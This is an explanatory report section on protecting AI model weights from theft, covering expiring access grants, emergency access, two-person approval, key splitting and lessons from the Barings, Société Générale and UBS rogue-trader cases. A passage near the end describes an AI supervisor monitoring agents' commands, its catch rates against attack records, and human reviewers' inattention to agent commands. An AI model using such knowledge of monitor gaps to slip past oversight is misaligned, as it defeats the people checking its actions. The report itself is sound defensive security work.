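Expiry ends the permission but does not undo what the person did with it. Someone with a four-hour grant could copy files somewhere the grant does not cover, or start a program that runs all night. Google warns that an account with command-line access to a production service could steal more credentials or gain lasting access. A developer therefore has to stop a person's programs when their grant ends and limit which commands the grant allows. Downloaded code can also outlast a permission, and RAND suggests letting people view sensitive code in a browser instead of keeping a local copy.

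### What a 180-fold cut in exposure is worth

Suppose 200 people have standing access to the weights. Over a year, that is 200 × 8,760 hours = 1,752,000 person-hours of access. If the developer removes access for 180 of them and gives each of the remaining 20 ten four-hour grants a month, the total falls to 20 × 10 × 12 × 4 = 9,600 person-hours a year, about 180 times fewer. Cutting the number of people reduces the total by a factor of 10, and cutting the hours per person reduces it by a factor of about 18.

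The full reduction applies to an outsider who steals an employee's credentials and has to use them at once. With standing access, stealing any of the 200 accounts lets the outsider reach the weights. Just-in-time access cuts this to 20 accounts, each of which can reach the weights only 5.5 percent of the time.

The benefit of expiring access shrinks if an outsider can stay in the account unnoticed. With ten grants a month, a new one starts every 73 hours on average. If the grants are evenly spaced, the outsider's chance of finding one open rises quickly with time in the account.

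| Time the outsider controls the account | Chance that a grant is open at some point | Reduction in risk compared with 200 people with standing access |
|---|---|---|
| A moment | 5.5% | about 180-fold |
| One day | 38% | about 26-fold |
| Three days or more | 100% | 10-fold |

The table assumes the outsider can use the grant once the employee has opened it. Detecting intruders within hours therefore helps a developer with just-in-time access much more than one with standing access, where the intruder can reach the weights immediately.

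An employee who wants to steal the weights can, like the patient outsider, wait for their next piece of legitimate work, which is never more than three days away, or invent a reason to ask for access sooner. Only the cut from 200 people to 20 reduces this risk. If one in 5,000 tries each year and half of attempts succeed, 200 people would produce one theft every 50 years on average, and 20 would produce one every 500 years. Dividing the risk by the full 180 would wrongly suggest one theft in about 9,000 years.

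Even the tenfold cut holds only if the other 180 people cannot request access. If they can, the developer relies on the request process to prevent theft. An approver may refuse an odd request, which lowers s. A thief may decide against it if they must give their name and a reason and leave a log, which lowers p. The size of both effects is unknown.

Short grants can also interrupt copying. Moving two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take slightly longer than a four-hour grant allows, but an employee could finish during the next one. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would copy a smaller version, compressed to four bits per weight, because such versions still perform decently.

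### Emergency access

When the systems that grant access fail, engineers need another way in, called break-glass access. Barrett and colleagues describe it as a route that bypasses the authorization system completely, so a thief who can use it avoids every step of the request process.

For its most critical services, Google requires another person's approval even for emergency access. One person can act alone only in a lockout, when staff have no other way back into its systems. That person uses keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the complete session.

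Under the fallback plan that Czapiński and Wolafka presented, if the approval system is down, an engineer can contact the team responsible for it or ask to act alone with a stated reason, which should alert the security team. If the safe proxy is down, the engineer asks for temporary membership of the groups with direct access, the arrangement that Zero Touch Prod was meant to replace. An employee able to break the proxy could therefore do so to get direct access.

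Recordings of emergency sessions are also limited as evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that logging the start of an open-ended session shows little about what the person did, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the tools that record commands. They favour having teammates review each use of emergency access, because a colleague can notice when someone repeatedly uses it to reach data they do not need. Such a review can stop repeated misuse, but it happens too late to prevent a theft on the first use.

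AI developers can set stricter emergency access rules for weights than for the services that run on them. When a chatbot goes down, engineers have to restart programs and redirect traffic quickly, but they rarely have to read the weights. Emergency access can therefore let them restart the service without letting them copy the model. RAND's SL5 benchmark goes further, ruling out any alternative way to recover encryption keys and putting security well ahead of keeping the service running. Under that rule, a developer that lost its keys would also lose the copy of the model those keys protected.

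### How access grows back

Developers have to keep cutting access after the first round of cuts. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a June 2024 conference talk, observes that engineers commonly drift into routines that require them to access live systems every day, even at companies with strong security programmes. Exceptions to security controls also build up. When Anthropic described its new protections in May 2025, its remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses".

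Counting shows when privileged access is gradually growing. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking the number of people in production groups and how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. For model weights, a developer could count the people who can request access, the requests they make and how often they use emergency access, and have someone explain every increase.

Requests can also become so frequent that nobody examines them. The 20 people in the example make 2,400 requests a year, or about ten every working day, and most look alike. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that takes reviews seriously, audits become a formality and emergency access becomes routine. Shorter grants make this worse, since covering the same work with two-hour grants would take 4,800 requests a year.

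Google tries to reduce the number of access requests. Requests for its most critical services are so rare that a security team checks every one. Google also uses each audit to find out which missing tool made the request necessary, so that nobody has to ask for the same reason again. Requests are far more frequent at an AI developer whose staff each need ten access grants a month, and its approvals probably provide less protection than Google's.

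Zero Touch Prod suits tasks that engineers repeat, such as restarting a server or installing a new version. But researchers often write code to answer a question that came up the day before, and nobody can build a narrow tool for that in advance. Google says that in its own systems, requiring review of all code might slow the early stages of a new project, and that some programs must always run without this requirement. Its examples are experiments that use no sensitive data, so they would not cover research on the weights.

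The requests themselves take little time. If each one takes 15 minutes to write and approve, 2,400 requests use 600 hours a year, or 30 hours for each of the 20 people. Most of the burden falls on the 180 who lost access. Barrett and colleagues warn that people without a proper place to test their work will test it on live systems and get around the controls. Researchers who can no longer open a checkpoint will likewise look for a colleague who can, or press for an exception, unless the developer gives them another way to run their experiments.

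## Requiring two or more people for sensitive actions

Researchers who have lost direct access need someone else to grant it. Multi-party authorization enforces this dependence by blocking a sensitive action until two or more people have approved it. This mainly lowers s, the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, because a thief must get past a colleague as well as the technical controls.

How far s falls depends on how carefully the colleague checks the request. The rule is extremely strong in theory because two thieves are unlikely to be in the same small group by chance, but it is much weaker if the colleague approves requests without reading them.

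### Which actions need approval

In a July 2023 post, Anthropic argued that the rule should cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues let each company draw up its own list of operations, emphasizing those that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys that protect them.

If the list of actions that require approval is too short, a thief can get around it. Someone who needs approval to read a weights file but not to change the program that serves the model can make that program write the weights somewhere else. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes requiring multi-party approval both to reach storage that holds weights and to merge code into the branch from which OpenAI deploys its research infrastructure. Anthropic reported similar rules in 2025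 for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviewers, critical parts have a designated team, and every change carries a cryptographic signature.

Requiring approval for every action would slow down the response to emergencies. In the text that the SL5 draft builds on, NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where safety depends on an immediate response. A developer can avoid most of the problem by requiring two people to start something dangerous and letting any one person stop it.

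OpenAI has proposed a rule of this kind for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review the documents and that each should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. These rules address dangerous training, not theft, but the same default suits requests for access to model weights, which should fail if no approver answers.

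### From request to approval

Suppose an engineer requests access to a checkpoint to find out why it produces garbled answers, and the system picks an approver. At OpenAI, an internal service called AccessManager sends each request to the approvers set by company policy for that resource. A sensible policy excludes the engineer's own second account, anyone who reports to the engineer and would find it hard to refuse, and anyone who wouldn't understand the task.

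Under the SL5 draft, at least one custodian cleared to SenL-5, the highest job sensitivity level, must take part in any operation on the weights. If five of 20 people are custodians, this cuts the number of pairs who could act together from 190 to 85. But those five would then have to split the 2,400 yearly requests in the earlier example, which is 480 each, or about two every working day.

The approver can judge only what the request shows, and "Need checkpoint for debugging" could come from an honest engineer or a thief. A useful request states which checkpoint is needed, which program will read it, on which machine and for how long, and whether any data can leave the machine. It also links to the bug report. The approver can then narrow the request, for example by allowing a diagnostic program to run but not allowing the checkpoint to be copied.

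The approval must also apply to that request alone. Otherwise, the engineer could get approval for a harmless script and then swap in one that copies the file. To prevent this, the system can calculate a fingerprint, called a hash, from the full request and the program's code. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. The approver signs the fingerprint with a personal security key. Before releasing any data, the storage system recalculates the fingerprint from what the engineer is actually running and checks it against the signed one. It also checks that the requester and approver are different people and that the approval hasn't expired.

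NIST suggests rotating approval duties to reduce collusion. If the system draws the approver at random from 19 colleagues, a thief can't choose an accomplice to approve the request. But this only delays the pair, because an engineer who makes ten requests a month has a 42 percent chance (1 − (18/19)^10) that at least one goes to a particular colleague, and over a year it is almost certain. Software could also flag two people who approve each other's requests unusually often, or require an approver from another team for the riskiest requests.

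### Splitting a key among several people

The process above is workflow approval, in which software checks that the right people have agreed. Anyone who can change that software, administrators in particular, can skip the check. The SL5 draft also accepts a cryptographic method that doesn't rely on software to count approvals. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the decryption key among several people, so that no one person has it.

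The usual way to split a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line y = 42 + 17x. The three people receive one point each: (1, 59), (2, 76) and (3, 93). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 42. One person alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

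To require m people instead of two, the developer replaces the line with a curve that takes m points to pin down:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹ (mod q)

K is the key, the other coefficients are random, and person number i receives f(i). "Mod q" means that numbers wrap around at a large prime q, like hours on a clock. This ensures that m − 1 people together learn nothing about K.

The developer chooses the number of holders, n, and the number who must cooperate, m, to balance the risk of theft against the risk of lockout. If each of five holders is unreachable 10 percent of the time, a rule that needs all five works 59 percent of the time, while one that needs any three works 99 percent of the time. Under the three-holder rule, at least three holders would have to be corrupt to recover the key for theft.

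A split key has weaknesses that workflow approval doesn't. Holders who meet in private can combine their shares without giving a reason or leaving a log, unless the shares are stored in hardware that records each use. In the simplest version, the machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so whoever controls that machine can copy it. Some schemes avoid this by having each holder do part of the decryption separately, but the decrypted weights must still exist somewhere for the model to run.

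Routine requests need workflow approval, because gathering three people ten times a day would be impractical. Splitting a key among several people works better for keys that staff rarely use, such as a master key or the backup that recovers it.

### What developers have disclosed

In its 2023 post, Anthropic called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI systems. It compared the practice to vaults that need two people's keys to open and to similar review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. In the design it described, nobody has persistent access to critical systems, and staff request temporary access from a coworker and give a business reason. Large technology companies already used this pattern widely, and Anthropic thought that even new AI labs without large budgets could adopt it. It also suggested that governments require such practices from the AI companies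 and cloud providers they buy from.

By May 2025, Anthropic required a second person to approve every employee request for access to weights. In its announcement of the change, the company described this as established practice elsewhere, whereas it considered its egress limits more specific to weights. It said in a fuller report that compromising any one account had become less likely to expose the weights. Anthropic also required outside partners that host its models to have several people review code and to control access through approvals.

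The 2023 design allowed no standing access, but Anthropic has since described only reductions in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that a security drive begun in April cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Any account that keeps standing access to weights can be used without anyone's approval, so requiring a second person's approval protects the weights only to the extent that the company has removed standing access.

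OpenAI reported in 2024 that access to sensitive resources expires unless staff renew it. It also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to people asking for access, and relied on human approvers to catch wrong suggestions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights. That wording doesn't cover released models, though OpenAI keeps most of their weights secret too.

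In their accounts of the rule, the companies don't say how many requests are made, what share approvers refuse, or what the results were of any tests with fake requests. Outsiders can therefore tell that a second person has to agree, but not how carefully that person reviews each request.

The SL5 draft extends the rule to physical spaces, requiring two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected network. Anyone without the highest clearance, including vendors, needs a constant escort. Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorisation by the limits of private vetting. They argue that if a company can't reliably spot a sophisticated attacker's recruit, it should make sure that one recruit can't take a sensitive action alone.

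### Why inattention matters more than chance collusion

Suppose 20 people can request access to the weights and approve each other's requests. Each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, a more pessimistic estimate than the 1 in 5,000 used earlier. If nobody checks the requests and every attempt succeeds, the expected number of thefts is 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 a year, or one per century.

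With a perfectly careful approver, a theft needs two corrupt people. Twenty people form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs. If people turn independently, the chance that both members of a given pair turn in the same year is 0.0005 × 0.0005, so the expected number of corrupt pairs is

190 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.00005 a year

or about one every 21,000 years. But if approvers wave through one dishonest request in five, a thief doesn't need an accomplice, and the expected number of thefts is

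20 × 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year

This is about 40 times as many.

| Who checks the request | Expected thefts per year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Approvers who miss one dishonest request in five | 0.002 | 500 years |
| Approvers who miss one in 20 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Approvers who miss none, so that two people must turn by chance | 0.00005 | 21,000 years |

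Chance collusion is the larger risk only if approvers miss fewer than about one in 210 dishonest requests. At higher miss rates, a developer gains more from making approvers attentive than from preventing chance collusion.

The one-in-five figure also holds only if the thief gets a single try. If a refusal has no consequences, the thief can ask again with a better excuse. If the approvers decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 67 percent after five tries and 89 percent after ten. The security team therefore needs to see every refusal and look into any that the requester can't explain.

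A second approver would cut the miss rate from one in five to one in 25 if the two judged each request independently. Their judgments may not be independent, because each can assume that the other has read the request.

A careful approver also can't do much to stop an employee who waits for a genuine task, because nothing will look wrong with the request. If the approved access allows copying, the risk returns to 0.01 a year, the same as with no approver. Approval prevents the theft only if it covers a single program that can't copy the file, so it is very important to tie approvals to exact actions.

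### Recruiting the second person

The figure of one corrupt pair in 21,000 years assumes that people become corrupt independently of one another. That assumption can fail, because a thief who needs an accomplice can ask a colleague to help.

If the thief asks one colleague, who agrees one time in ten, the expected number of thefts is 20 × 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, about 20 times the figure for chance collusion. The risk then depends on how likely a colleague is to agree and how likely one who refuses is to report the approach, and no longer on the number of possible pairs.

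Suppose 5 percent of colleagues would agree to help a thief, 50 percent would report the thief, and the rest would refuse and stay silent. A thief who keeps asking until someone agrees or reports them succeeds about 9 percent of the time (0.05 / 0.55). If only 10 percent would report the thief, the success rate rises to about a third. Requiring a second signature is much more effective when staff know whom to tell and trust the company to treat them fairly.

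Insiders sometimes recruit others. The Navy radioman John Walker recruited a fellow radioman, his brother and his son into his spying. His daughter, who was in the Army, refused, but the FBI began investigating him only years later, after his former wife reported him. A developer should not assume that everyone who refuses such an approach will report it to the security team.

A foreign intelligence service can also recruit two employees separately and put them in touch, if the first stays in place long enough. Suppose anyone who turns remains undetected for ten years, a little longer than Aldrich Ames did. When one of the 20 people turns, each of the other 19 has about a 0.5 percent chance of having turned already. Corrupt pairs would form 20 × 0.0005 × 19 × 0.005 ≈ 0.001 times a year, again about 20 times the first estimate, even if nobody recruits a colleague. Reassessment helps because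 removing one member breaks the pair.

Similarly, an outsider who steals one person's credentials needs a second account to open the weights. But taking over two accounts may not be twice as hard if both people use the same type of laptop and software and one flaw works on both. Security keys that need a physical touch help, but an outsider who controls an approver's laptop may be able to show one request on the screen while the approver signs another.

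### How carefully people check

The best evidence from inside an AI developer concerns staff who approve the actions of AI agents. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Code, its programming tool, usually shows an employee any command that isn't on that person's approved list before running it. The company judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task, and thought this was probably because people stop being careful when almost every command is harmless. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

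Colleagues' requests for weights are rarer than agent commands, and the approver's name stays on the record, which should encourage care. But refusing a colleague is socially harder than refusing a program, and dishonest requests are extremely rare. In the 20-person example, staff make 2,400 requests a year and a thief appears about once every 100 years, so about one request in 240,000 would be a thief's attempt to get the weights. An approver who handles 120 requests a year would see one every 2,000 years on average.

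Anthropic found a related problem in its training process. According to its August 2026 post, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, and human reviewers decided what to do about them. Reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Faults were common, and the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use during a review that lasted about a month. If reviewers make such mistakes when problems are frequent and software points them out, approvers who see almost no bad requests and get no warning will probably do worse. Anthropic doesn't say how often its reviewers were wrong, so its post doesn't provide a miss rate for the arithmetic above.

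Software could do some of the checking, since it doesn't get bored. Anthropic tested an AI supervisor that reads the commands and code edits of the company's AI agents. It caught 91 percent of 187 synthetic records of subtle attacks, 98 percent of 46 attack records from outside researchers, and all 37 in a simpler set from the UK AI Security Institute. It also caught all five real records that staff had edited to include an attack, though staff hadn't refined those attacks by testing them against a monitor, as a determined thief might.

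These results cover one stage of a longer review process. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week, so a second model removed common false alarms and a third summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full records a week. Anthropic had not tested how many real attacks the second model discarded. An access request also contains much less evidence than a full record of an agent's actions.

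If a similar tool missed 9 percent of dishonest requests and its mistakes were independent of the approvers', the combined miss rate would fall from one in five to about one in 55, and expected thefts would fall from 0.002 to 0.00018 a year. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because a well-written excuse could fool both the tool and the approvers. The tool is still worth having if it flags details that people tend to skip, such as a program that reads far more of the checkpoint than the stated task needs.

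A developer can directly measure how often its approvers miss dishonest requests by sending them fake ones. If it mixed 50 fakes into the year's 2,400 real requests and approvers approved ten of them, the estimated miss rate would be 20 percent, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33 percent. The tests would also make approvers more careful, because about one request in 50 would now be bad instead of one in 240,000. For this to work, the fakes must look like what a clever thief would write, and the system must block the access they request even when an approver says yes.

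## What banks learned from segregation of duties and rogue traders

Banks rely on segregation of duties, which means splitting a process so that the person who carries out a step cannot also record or check it. Unlike two-person approval, which stops anyone from taking an action alone, this lets a trader buy and sell alone while other people record the trades, settle them and measure the risk. An approver who signs requests without reading them gives almost no protection, and banks have lost billions because people who should have checked a colleague believed what the colleague told them.

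The best-documented failures involve rogue traders, employees who make unauthorised trades with the bank's money and hide them. Official reports on three of these cases explain which control should have stopped the trader and why it did not.

### Who trades, who settles and who measures risk

Traders work in a bank's front office. The back office confirms each trade with the other party and moves the money. Between them, a middle office and other control staff check traders' positions and profits. In 2008, French rules required the units that commit a bank to trades to be strictly independent of the units that validate and settle those trades and monitor their risk.

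| Job | What the person does | What a trader could do by holding this job too |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation and settlement | Checks each trade with the counterparty and pays or collects the money | Record a trade that never happened, or hide one that did |
| Profit checking | Works out what each trader's positions have earned | Report a loss as a profit and collect a bonus on it |
| Risk measurement | Compares positions with the trader's limits | Hold positions far above the limit unnoticed |

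A trader might buy 1,000 contracts on an exchange and then enter a fake sale of 1,000 contracts in the bank's system. The bank's records show no risk because the two trades cancel out, but the exchange has a record of only the purchase. A clerk who compares the exchange's statement with the bank's records will find the mismatch, which banks call a break. This check works only if the clerk gets the statement directly from the exchange and does not let the trader explain the break away.

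### Barings: one man on both sides

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British bank more than 230 years old. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Barings allowed him to trade on small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which involves little risk. Instead, he bet on Japanese shares and bonds without authority for two and a half years, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official British inquiry. He had lost £827 million by February 27, 1995, and closing his positions raised the total to £927 million. The group had recorded capital of only about £350 million, and it collapsed.

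As general manager, Leeson effectively controlled both trading and settlement, so he could alter the records of his own trades and hide the losses in secret accounts. He formally reported to several managers through different lines, but the inquiry found that nobody seemed to have ultimate responsibility for monitoring him.

Barings had many warnings. Internal auditors pointed out many of the weaknesses in August 1994, but managers acted on their recommendations too slowly or not at all. At one point, Leeson's supposedly low-risk trading produced more than 60 percent of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business. By the end, Barings had sent Singapore twice the group's capital. The Independent reported that in November 1994 the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, suggested another visit to Singapore, and that he was still pressing for one in January. According to the trade-press article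 *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, the London securities arm received daily details of the payments the exchange demanded on his trades.

An outside auditor also missed the problem. The finance minister told the British Parliament that the auditor of the Singapore company had judged its controls satisfactory, which he found hard to reconcile with the lack of segregation (Hansard, 1995). The inquiry blamed a near-total failure of controls and confusion among managers rather than complex products, and listed clear segregation of duties among its five main lessons.

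### Société Générale: separation that existed on paper

Unlike Barings, the French bank Société Générale had separate departments for trading, operations and risk. Its trader Jérôme Kerviel still cost it €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, dates the fraud from 2005 to January 2008. In the last weeks of the fraud, he built up a €49 billion bet on European share indexes, although his whole desk had a risk limit of €125 million.

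The limit applied to net positions, so Kerviel entered fake trades in the opposite direction to bring the net figure down. The inspectors found 947 of them. He chose types of trade that nobody would confirm for some time, such as trades with a distant start date or with another company in the group, then cancelled them before anyone checked and entered new ones. He also had to hide his profits, which reached €1.5 billion in 2007, because his authorised work could not have earned them. He hid them with another 115 pairs of fake trades and at least nine false adjustments to the value of his positions.

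The bank's computers did not enforce the separation between departments. Only trading assistants were supposed to make these adjustments, but the system let traders make them too. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, found that traders on Kerviel's desk had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades, and that a project to remove those rights was not due to reach the desk until 2008 (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008). In 2006, the bank had also stopped checking the adjustments daily after automating the monthly check, so Kerviel only had to remove his before the end of each month.

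Kerviel's trading assistant was supposed to provide the first check on him and reported to the operations division, not to the trading desk. The inspectors found that the assistant had entered almost 15 percent of the fake trades, and suspected collusion. They couldn't question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. The regulator found that, in practice, the assistants in this case were not independent enough from traders.

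For two and a half months in early 2007, Kerviel had no direct manager, and he approved the March results of his main trading account himself. By the end of that month, his hidden position had reached €5.5 billion.

*Mission Green* lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading, 39 of them directly linked to the fraud. Staff usually followed their procedures. They asked him about an anomaly, accepted his answer and made sure the discrepancy went away. He forged seven emails to support his answers. In November 2007, the exchange Eurex wrote to ask about his strategy, mentioning purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. The compliance department passed his explanations to his manager, who did not react.

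The alerts came from about a dozen different checks. Nobody saw them all, and the regulator noted that the bank had no system for spotting a large number of anomalies from one trader. Of the 39 directly linked alerts, 38 failed to expose him. These failures were not independent, because each team relied on Kerviel for the explanation. If they had been independent, and each alert had a 10 percent chance of leading to a proper investigation, the chance of all 38 failing would have been about 2 percent (0.9^38).

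Mediapart, a French news site, reports that Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew about his excesses, and that they denied it. The inspectors, who worked for the bank, sided with the superiors on the fake trades and the size of the positions, but found that an earlier manager had tolerated smaller unauthorised intraday bets.

The alert that led to Kerviel's discovery came on January 7, 2008, when risk staff saw an implausibly large exposure to one counterparty. Eight fake trades had caused it, but the staff suspected an error. A member of the support team asked Kerviel about it and later admitted not having understood his answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on January 9, and the team closed the case the next day.

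But the accounting department had received a copy of the data on January 8 to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold, and a week later the trades appeared in that calculation. Kerviel offered more explanations and forged documents. On January 19, the bank checked with the supposed counterparty and found that the trades did not exist. The bank uncovered the fraud because it had a copy of the records that Kerviel could not change and because it checked with someone other than him.

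The regulator reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. It found that the bank's internal auditors had already identified some of the weaknesses, but that the bank had been slow to fix them because it underestimated the risk.

### UBS: the lessons of 2008, applied badly

The Société Générale case prompted the Swiss bank UBS to review its own defences in July 2008. Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London branch, began hiding unauthorised trades that December. By the time UBS discovered them in September 2011, he had lost $2.3 billion, mostly in the last few months. The *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, describes what went wrong.

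UBS had three lines of defence on paper. The first was supervisors and the operations division, which settled trades; the second was finance, risk and compliance staff; and the third was internal audit. Adoboli, too, used fake trades to get past them. The system let him record a trade with a counterparty called "internal", without naming another desk or creating the matching trade on its books. He also recorded real trades late and invented others with distant settlement dates.

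The 2008 review had found that reports on cancelled and changed trades weren't working and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. UBS responded with a computer system that sent supervisors alerts about unusual trading. When Adoboli's desk moved to a new division in April 2011, the system kept sending one of the main reports to his former supervisor, who was no longer responsible for the desk. The equivalent report for futures did not work until August 26, 2011, and from then on went only to the traders. The review had also suggested a specific check of Adoboli's business area, but UBS later decided that a recent audit had made this unnecessary.

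Other warnings reached the right people. Adoboli's desk earned $9 million in 2010 and $73 million in the first half of 2011, and his managers did not ask how. The desk broke its risk limits four times in under four weeks, and once the supervisor congratulated it on the day's profit while reminding it to ask permission. In August 2011, Adoboli asked the staff who checked profits to set aside $1.6 billion of gains and losses, and a junior employee did not properly challenge the request.

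The operations division found some of the breaks that Adoboli's trades caused, but its staff saw their job as helping traders clear breaks, not questioning them. Some middle office staff hoped to become traders, and the investigation thought this might have made them side with the front office. The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million, reduced from £42.4 million because the bank settled early.

### What the traders brought from earlier jobs

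Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* reports that Leeson rose from a settlements job in Singapore, where he had developed and installed the back-office system. When he took charge of trading, he kept control of settlement.

Kerviel had also worked in a support job. Société Générale told the French authorities that he had been in the middle office and knew the control procedures well, according to the *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), a report to the French prime minister. This knowledge fits the way he timed his cancellations and varied his methods so that he seldom dealt with the same control staff. There is no sign that he used permissions left over from his old job. The inspectors found no case in which he used a colleague's login without the colleague's knowledge, and traders in general could use the adjustment function.

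The FSA's notice does not describe Adoboli's earlier jobs, so it cannot show whether he fits the same pattern. The *Final Notice* (2015) from the FCA, which replaced the FSA, shows only that he held an approved role at UBS from November 2007, about a year before the concealment began.

Taking away old permissions would therefore have stopped Leeson but not Kerviel. A bank cannot erase what a former controller knows, but it can make that knowledge less useful. If staff had checked the adjustments on random days instead of at the end of the month, Kerviel could not have known when to remove his.

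### Compulsory leave and independent confirmation

After the loss, Société Générale added controls aimed at the methods Kerviel had used. The accounting firm PwC (2008) reviewed the bank's progress up to the end of April, three months after the discovery.

| New control | What Kerviel had done | PwC's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm trades within the bank and its group | Entered fake trades with a subsidiary | Working |
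| Check cancelled and changed trades | Cancelled fake trades before anyone confirmed them | Working in equities; incomplete in fixed income |
| Check trades with distant start dates | Used the delay before confirmation | Working in equities; not in fixed income, partly because of a backlog |
| Limit the total size of positions, as well as the net size | Used fake trades to bring the net figure down | Working in fixed income; unfinished in equities |
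| Monitor payments to exchanges on futures | Ran up large payments that staff never analysed by account | Not working, for technical reasons |
| Monitor minimum consecutive leave | Avoided taking leave | Working, but PwC wanted a longer minimum in Asia |

PwC reviewed only the businesses where the bank thought the work was far enough along, so the rest of the bank may have been further behind. PwC warned that some of the new checks flagged routine trades, which added to the workload of the staff who ran the checks. The bank also planned to end traders' ability to edit data in middle office systems.

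Compulsory leave helps banks catch fraud because many frauds need daily attention. Kerviel had to keep replacing his fake trades and answering questions about them. If he had been away for two weeks, some trades would have come up for confirmation, and a colleague would have had to deal with the questions. For this to work, the bank must cut off the person's remote access and give the stand-in full charge of the work. Most banks set the minimum in consecutive days because a string of single days off would leave no long gap. Société Générale's minimum was ten days in most places and five in Asia, where PwC recommended raising it to ten for high-risk staff.

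The bank already had leave rules in 2007, which the regulator considered especially important for trading, but managers did not enforce them. The head of Kerviel's department formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times and accepted his explanation that his father had died. Many people avoid holidays for innocent reasons, so a manager who treats reluctance as a warning sign will mostly suspect honest staff. If the bank enforces leave, managers don't need to judge why someone is reluctant to take it.

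The evidence that compulsory leave catches fraud is mostly indirect. PwC checked whether the bank was monitoring leave, not whether the rule would expose a trader. The inspectors also examined 315 other trading staff, selected for signs such as few absences, unusual profits or trades like Kerviel's, and found no other fraud of the same kind. That gives some reassurance about the bank but doesn't test the leave rule.

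The evidence for independent confirmation is better. Kerviel explained away dozens of alerts, but within a day of contacting the supposed counterparty, the bank knew his story was false. A single case cannot show how often confirmation works, and confirmation would fail if the trader had an accomplice at the other firm.

### Applying segregation to model weights

At an AI developer, an engineer who works with model weights should not also be able to grant access to them, edit the access logs or decide what triggers an alert. The developer needs to test this in the systems themselves, because Société Générale's organisation chart showed a separation that its software did not enforce. It can check for the same gap by logging in as an ordinary researcher and trying to use the functions reserved for approvers.

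Alerts about model weights also need an owner whose job is to investigate them. Staff at UBS and Société Générale tried to make discrepancies disappear and succeeded, and a security team judged on how fast it closes tickets has the same incentive. The team should check a suspicious request with someone other than the requester, such as whoever reported the bug the requester claims to be fixing. It should also count alerts per person across all its systems, since Kerviel's 74 alerts were much more suspicious together than separately.

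The UBS case shows that after a team moves, reports meant for its supervisor can keep going to the wrong person for months, even if each employee's own permissions are correct. A developer can catch this by sending a test alert after every change of manager and checking that the new manager responds.

At all three banks, internal auditors had found relevant weaknesses before the loss came to light. UBS's auditors reported gaps in the alert system in July 2011, with a deadline of December 31 to fix them, and the bank discovered the fraud in September. For the most serious gaps in controls on model weights, an AI developer can suspend the affected access until it has fixed them.

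### Why banks have more time

Late detection still helps a bank, which can close a bad position and limit the loss, but it does not help a developer whose weights have already been copied. Société Générale sold Kerviel's €49 billion position in three days, and it would have had no loss from his index bets if it had caught him on December 31, 2007, when he had closed them at a profit. Barings might have survived if it had discovered Leeson's losses at the end of 1994, when they stood at just over £200 million.

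Outsiders also help banks detect unauthorized trades. Every real trade has a counterparty with its own record, and Eurex wrote to Société Générale because it could see the trades. When someone copies a file at an AI developer, the original stays in place and no outside party has a reason to ask about it. The developer therefore has to produce the independent record itself, by logging outgoing data on systems that its engineers cannot alter.

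Compulsory leave transfers badly for a related reason, which is that a thief who copies the weights in an afternoon has nothing to maintain afterwards. As with rescreening, the chance of catching a theft in progress depends on how long the theft takes. Leave once a year, on a date the employee could not choose, would interrupt a three-month theft about 25 percent of the time and a one-day theft about 0.3 percent of the time. Leave is more useful against an administrator who has to suppress the same warning every week.

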